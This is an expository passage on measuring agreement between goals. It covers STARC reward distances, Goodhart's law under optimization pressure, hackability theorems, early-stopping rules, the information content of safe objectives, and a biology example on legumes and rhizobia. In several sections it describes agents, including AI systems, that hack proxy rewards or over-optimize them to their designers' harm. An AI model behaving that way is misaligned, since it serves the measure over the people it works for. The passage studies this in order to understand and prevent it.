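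To correct for this, we can subtract each traveller's average utility from their utilities and divide the resulting vector by its length. Equivalent utilities are then at distance 0, orthogonal ones at about 1.41, and exact opposites at 2. Someone who rates Bangkok at 1 and Cardiff at 3/4 is at distance 0.48 from our traveller.

Goals that give rewards along the way contain more differences of this kind. We saw that a traveller who gains 5 units on reaching the airport and loses 5 on leaving makes the same choices as one who doesn't care about airports. A move that pays 2 every time is also equivalent to one that pays 4 or 0 on the toss of a coin. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove these differences before measuring the distance. One of their methods replaces the reward for each move with

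average reward + γ × average value of where the move leads − value of where it starts

where γ discounts later rewards, and the values are those of somebody following a fixed rule for choosing moves, such as choosing at random. If we ignore discounting, the airport bonus disappears. It adds 5 to the reward for arriving, but it takes 5 off the value of being at the airport, since leaving now costs 5. The last two steps are to divide by the size of the result, which removes scale, and to measure the distance between the two goals.

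This distance is zero exactly when the two goals rank all *policies*, or rules for acting, in the same order. A small distance limits how badly we can do by one goal if we follow the other. A large distance guarantees that some change that is an improvement by the second goal would do substantial harm by the first. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of goals in small random worlds. One STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from pursuing the wrong goal, compared with 0.78 for two earlier distances.

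Estimating the distance is harder in a larger world. In a simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, a disguised version of the original goal should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a goal that added a second target, 1.38 for a random goal and 1.71 for the opposite goal. These estimates rank the goals correctly, but we couldn't conclude from a single estimate of 0.90 that two goals were the same.

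### Pursuing a goal too hard

Even exact agreement between two goals over most outcomes can be misleading. Suppose x is a number from 0 to 10, and goal U is to make x as large as possible. Goal V gives a score of x up to 8 and −20 above that. U and V rank all outcomes from 0 to 8 the same way, but at x = 10, where U is highest, V is at its lowest.

If every x from 0 to 10 is equally likely, U and V rank 64% of pairs the same way and 32% in opposite ways, for a score of 0.32, but their correlation is −0.53 because V falls so far. If x instead exceeds 8 only once in a thousand times, the goals agree on about 99.8% of pairs and their correlation is 0.93, so they seem very well aligned. We can pursue U harder by ranking outcomes by U and picking at random from a smaller and smaller top share of them. We can measure this pressure in bits, as with optimization power.

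| Share of outcomes we pick from | Bits | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 4.0 |
| Top half | 1 | 6.0 |
| Top 1/16 | 4 | 7.3 |
| Top 1/128 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Top 1/512 | 9 | −6.3 |
| Top 1/1,024 | 10 | −20 |

At first, pursuing U is good for V. Anyone who stopped measuring at four bits would expect more pressure to help.

This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result about when this happens, for a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. If very large errors are rare enough compared with very good outcomes, a high reading usually means a good outcome. As large errors become relatively more common, the highest readings come mostly from errors, and pursuing the measure further becomes first useless and then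 harmful. A correlation calculated from ordinary outcomes therefore can't show whether pursuing the measure will keep helping, because that depends on the rare extremes.

### When goals must part

The example of U and V involved a sharp drop, but two smooth goals can also diverge. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that if an agent can choose any policy, including those that pick actions at random with any probabilities, two goals are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

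The reason is easiest to see with weighted sums. Adding one unit of a and removing one of b raises 4a + 3b by 1 and lowers 3a + 4b by 1. Whenever two goals point in even slightly different directions, some small exchange helps one and harms the other. The cleaning robot that counted only the attic and the bedroom was safe because it could only clean a room or leave it. If it can also clean a room with some probability, it prefers a 10% chance of cleaning the attic to cleaning the kitchen for certain, and the owner doesn't.

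The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that the agent can reach every situation, and that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The paper shows that if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, then for every goal there is a second goal that differs from it, never opposes it, and isn't indifferent to everything.

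*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second result needs another condition. It fails if the policies all lie on a single line, for example if they differ only in how much time the agent moves from one task to another. Any goal that doesn't rank them all equally must then rank them in order from one end to the other, so two such goals give either the same ranking or exactly opposite rankings.

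These theorems show only that a conflict exists somewhere among the policies, not that an agent pursuing one goal will encounter it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* acknowledges that its standard is conservative. It also mentions a more pessimistic result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who showed in 2020 that pursuing a goal that leaves out some of what matters can be arbitrarily bad. Their proof assumes that each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of the other good things.

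*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how pursuing one goal can at first advance another and later set it back. Suppose the worker has ten hours to divide between a and b, produces one unit an hour, and raises 4a + 3b as steeply as possible. At first both kinds of work increase, in the ratio 4 to 3. When the hours run out, the worker has done 5.7 units of a and 4.3 of b, and the employer's value, 3a + 4b, is 34.3. The worker can then raise 4a + 3b only by doing more a and less b. By the time the worker does only a, 4a + 3b has risen from 35.7 to 40 and the employer's value has fallen to 30, even though the cosine between the two goals has been 0.96 throughout.

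The same thing happens with more dimensions. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, early progress towards one goal also serves the other. When the agent reaches a limit on what is possible, it has to change direction, and the new direction may harm the other goal. In small simulated worlds with random goals, Karwowski and colleagues found that progress on the other goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the goals, so we can't infer from it how often the measures people actually choose go wrong.

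They also worked out when to stop. If we know the angle is at most θ, we should stop once each further unit of change raises the measure by less than sin θ times the length of its arrow. The worker's measure rises by 5 per unit at first, but by only 0.7 once the hours have run out. The threshold for an angle of 16 degrees is 1.4, so the rule stops the worker at 34.3, before any harm is done. The rule guards against every goal within that angle, and most of them would have gained from continuing, so in the experiments it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of world. It gives no protection if the real angle is larger than we assumed.

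### How much a goal has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a goal must contain to be safe to pursue without limit. In their model, a designer gives a goal to an agent, such as an AI system, that knows its surroundings well enough to find the best policy for that goal. A result counts as a catastrophe if it is worse than a chosen threshold. The threshold lies below what the agent would achieve by acting without any information, and above what it would achieve by skilfully pursuing a random goal. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, while a very capable robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

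They prove that, to avoid catastrophe on average, the goal must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. D measures how far the threshold is above the results of pursuing a random goal, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome if it tried. If random goals lead to a value of about 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal needs at least 2.3 million bits.

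That is less than 300 kilobytes, so the formula doesn't by itself make safe goals unattainable. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic figures are far larger, since describing one outcome in full might take terabytes and the goal would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are rough guesses. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a room with an intact vase is good gives no information about the same room with the vase moved by a millimetre. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value within a group, but still assumes that the groups are independent. This is closer to how people's preferences work, but still far from it.

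The last theorem is more encouraging. Even if a goal can contain only a few bits about the designer's wishes, some goal within that limit does better than acting without information, provided the agent pursues it weakly enough. The theorem assumes that the uninformed policies that look best in advance sometimes turn out to differ in value. U and V showed the same pattern, with four bits of pressure better than none and far better than ten.

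### Beans and their bacteria

Biologists have measured something like alignment between species. Beans, clover and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small root lumps called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugars. Biologists measure whether the bacterial strains that reproduce best are also the ones that help the plant most, which doesn't require either partner to have a goal in the ordinary sense.

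Maren Friesen (2012), in *Widespread fitness alignment in the legume–rhizobium symbiosis*, collected the available experiments and found that bacteria that did more for their plants also tended to do better themselves. Friesen concluded that most unhelpful strains are defective rather than cheating.

Toby Kiers, William Ratcliff and Ford Denison objected in 2013 that many of these experiments gave each plant only one strain. A helpful strain then makes its plant grow, and the larger plant can feed more bacteria, so plant growth and bacterial numbers rise together. In a field, several strains usually share a plant, and a strain that keeps more resources for itself can benefit from the nitrogen its neighbours supply. The correlation from single-strain experiments may therefore be misleading.

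*Interspecific conflict and the evolution of ineffective rhizobia* (Gano-Cohen et al., 2019) then reported conflict between a wild Californian legume and its rhizobia. Some strains gave their hosts almost no benefit but reproduced unusually well inside them, and the least helpful strains tended to be the most common locally. This happened even when each plant had a single strain, so the 2013 objection can't be the whole explanation. The interests of legumes and rhizobia can evidently align for some strains and conditions and conflict for others, which a single overall correlation would hide.

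### Goals stated in different concepts

All these measures assume that both goals refer to the same outcomes. The thermostat's target is a sensor reading, while the family want to be comfortable. To compare the two, we have to know which air temperature produces each reading, and which temperatures feel comfortable given the humidity and what people are wearing. If the family are comfortable at 22 degrees and the sensor reads three degrees too low, a target of 19 suits them, although it would look three degrees too cold if we compared the numbers directly.

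A translation may also work only in some conditions. Suppose the farmer wants his new hen to be third in a flock of four, and his neighbour wants exactly two of the others to peck her. If the flock forms a straight line, these are the same goal, because the third hen is the one with two above her. Of the 64 possible pecking patterns, 24 satisfy the neighbour, but only six of those are straight lines. In the other 18, some of the hens peck in a circle and there is no third place. If the farmer ranks all such patterns last, as we supposed earlier, the two goals conflict there. If he has never thought about circles, we can't say how well the goals agree in those patterns until he decides what he would want.

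One general method is to describe both goals in terms of something more detailed that both depend on, such as who pecks whom, and then compare them with the measures above. This works for hens because there are only 64 possible patterns. It is much harder for a goal like comfort, because translating it means specifying which of countless physical arrangements count as comfortable, and people may disagree about that even after seeing them. The reader who pressed Wentworth about this asked what such a translation would look like. Wentworth acknowledged that the two goals might use different concepts, but didn't propose a method.

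Two parties who share goals and concepts may still favour different plans, because they may disagree about what the plans would do. Two travellers who both want to reach Cardiff will choose differently if only one of them believes the direct flight is running. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this conflict in the same way as hackability. Two models of the world are *exploitable* if, for a single goal, they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the range of policies is large enough, unless the models rank all policies in the same order or one of them makes every policy equally good. Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee a way to avoid this conflict, although it nearly always does for conflicts between goals.

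The paper also proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the order of two policies, some different goal would reverse them too, even with the right model. So we can't tell from that reversal alone whether two parties want different things or believe different things. The converse doesn't hold, because if rewards depend only on which action an agent takes, and never on where it leads, a mistake about the world can't explain why two agents disagree about which action is better.

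We can't make these comparisons for some things until we say how they are being used. Wentworth argues that a *planner*, a system that works out how to reach whatever goal it receives, is neither aligned nor misaligned by itself. Once we give it a goal, we can compare that goal with ours, and once we connect it to the world, we can compare its effects with the goal we gave it. He applies this to large language models, whose alignment on his view depends on how people connect and instruct them. A commenter replied that training may leave a model with tendencies that affect its behavior across many setups, especially when its instructions leave a lot unspecified. It would then make sense to ask how well the model itself is aligned. Wentworth allows for something similar in very advanced planners, which might work out how they are connected and steer towards the same result in every setup, though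 in 2025 he didn't think this was very relevant yet. The commenter's argument seems to need only a lasting tendency, which we could look for by giving the same model many different goals and connections and checking whether its effects keep departing from its instructions in the same direction.
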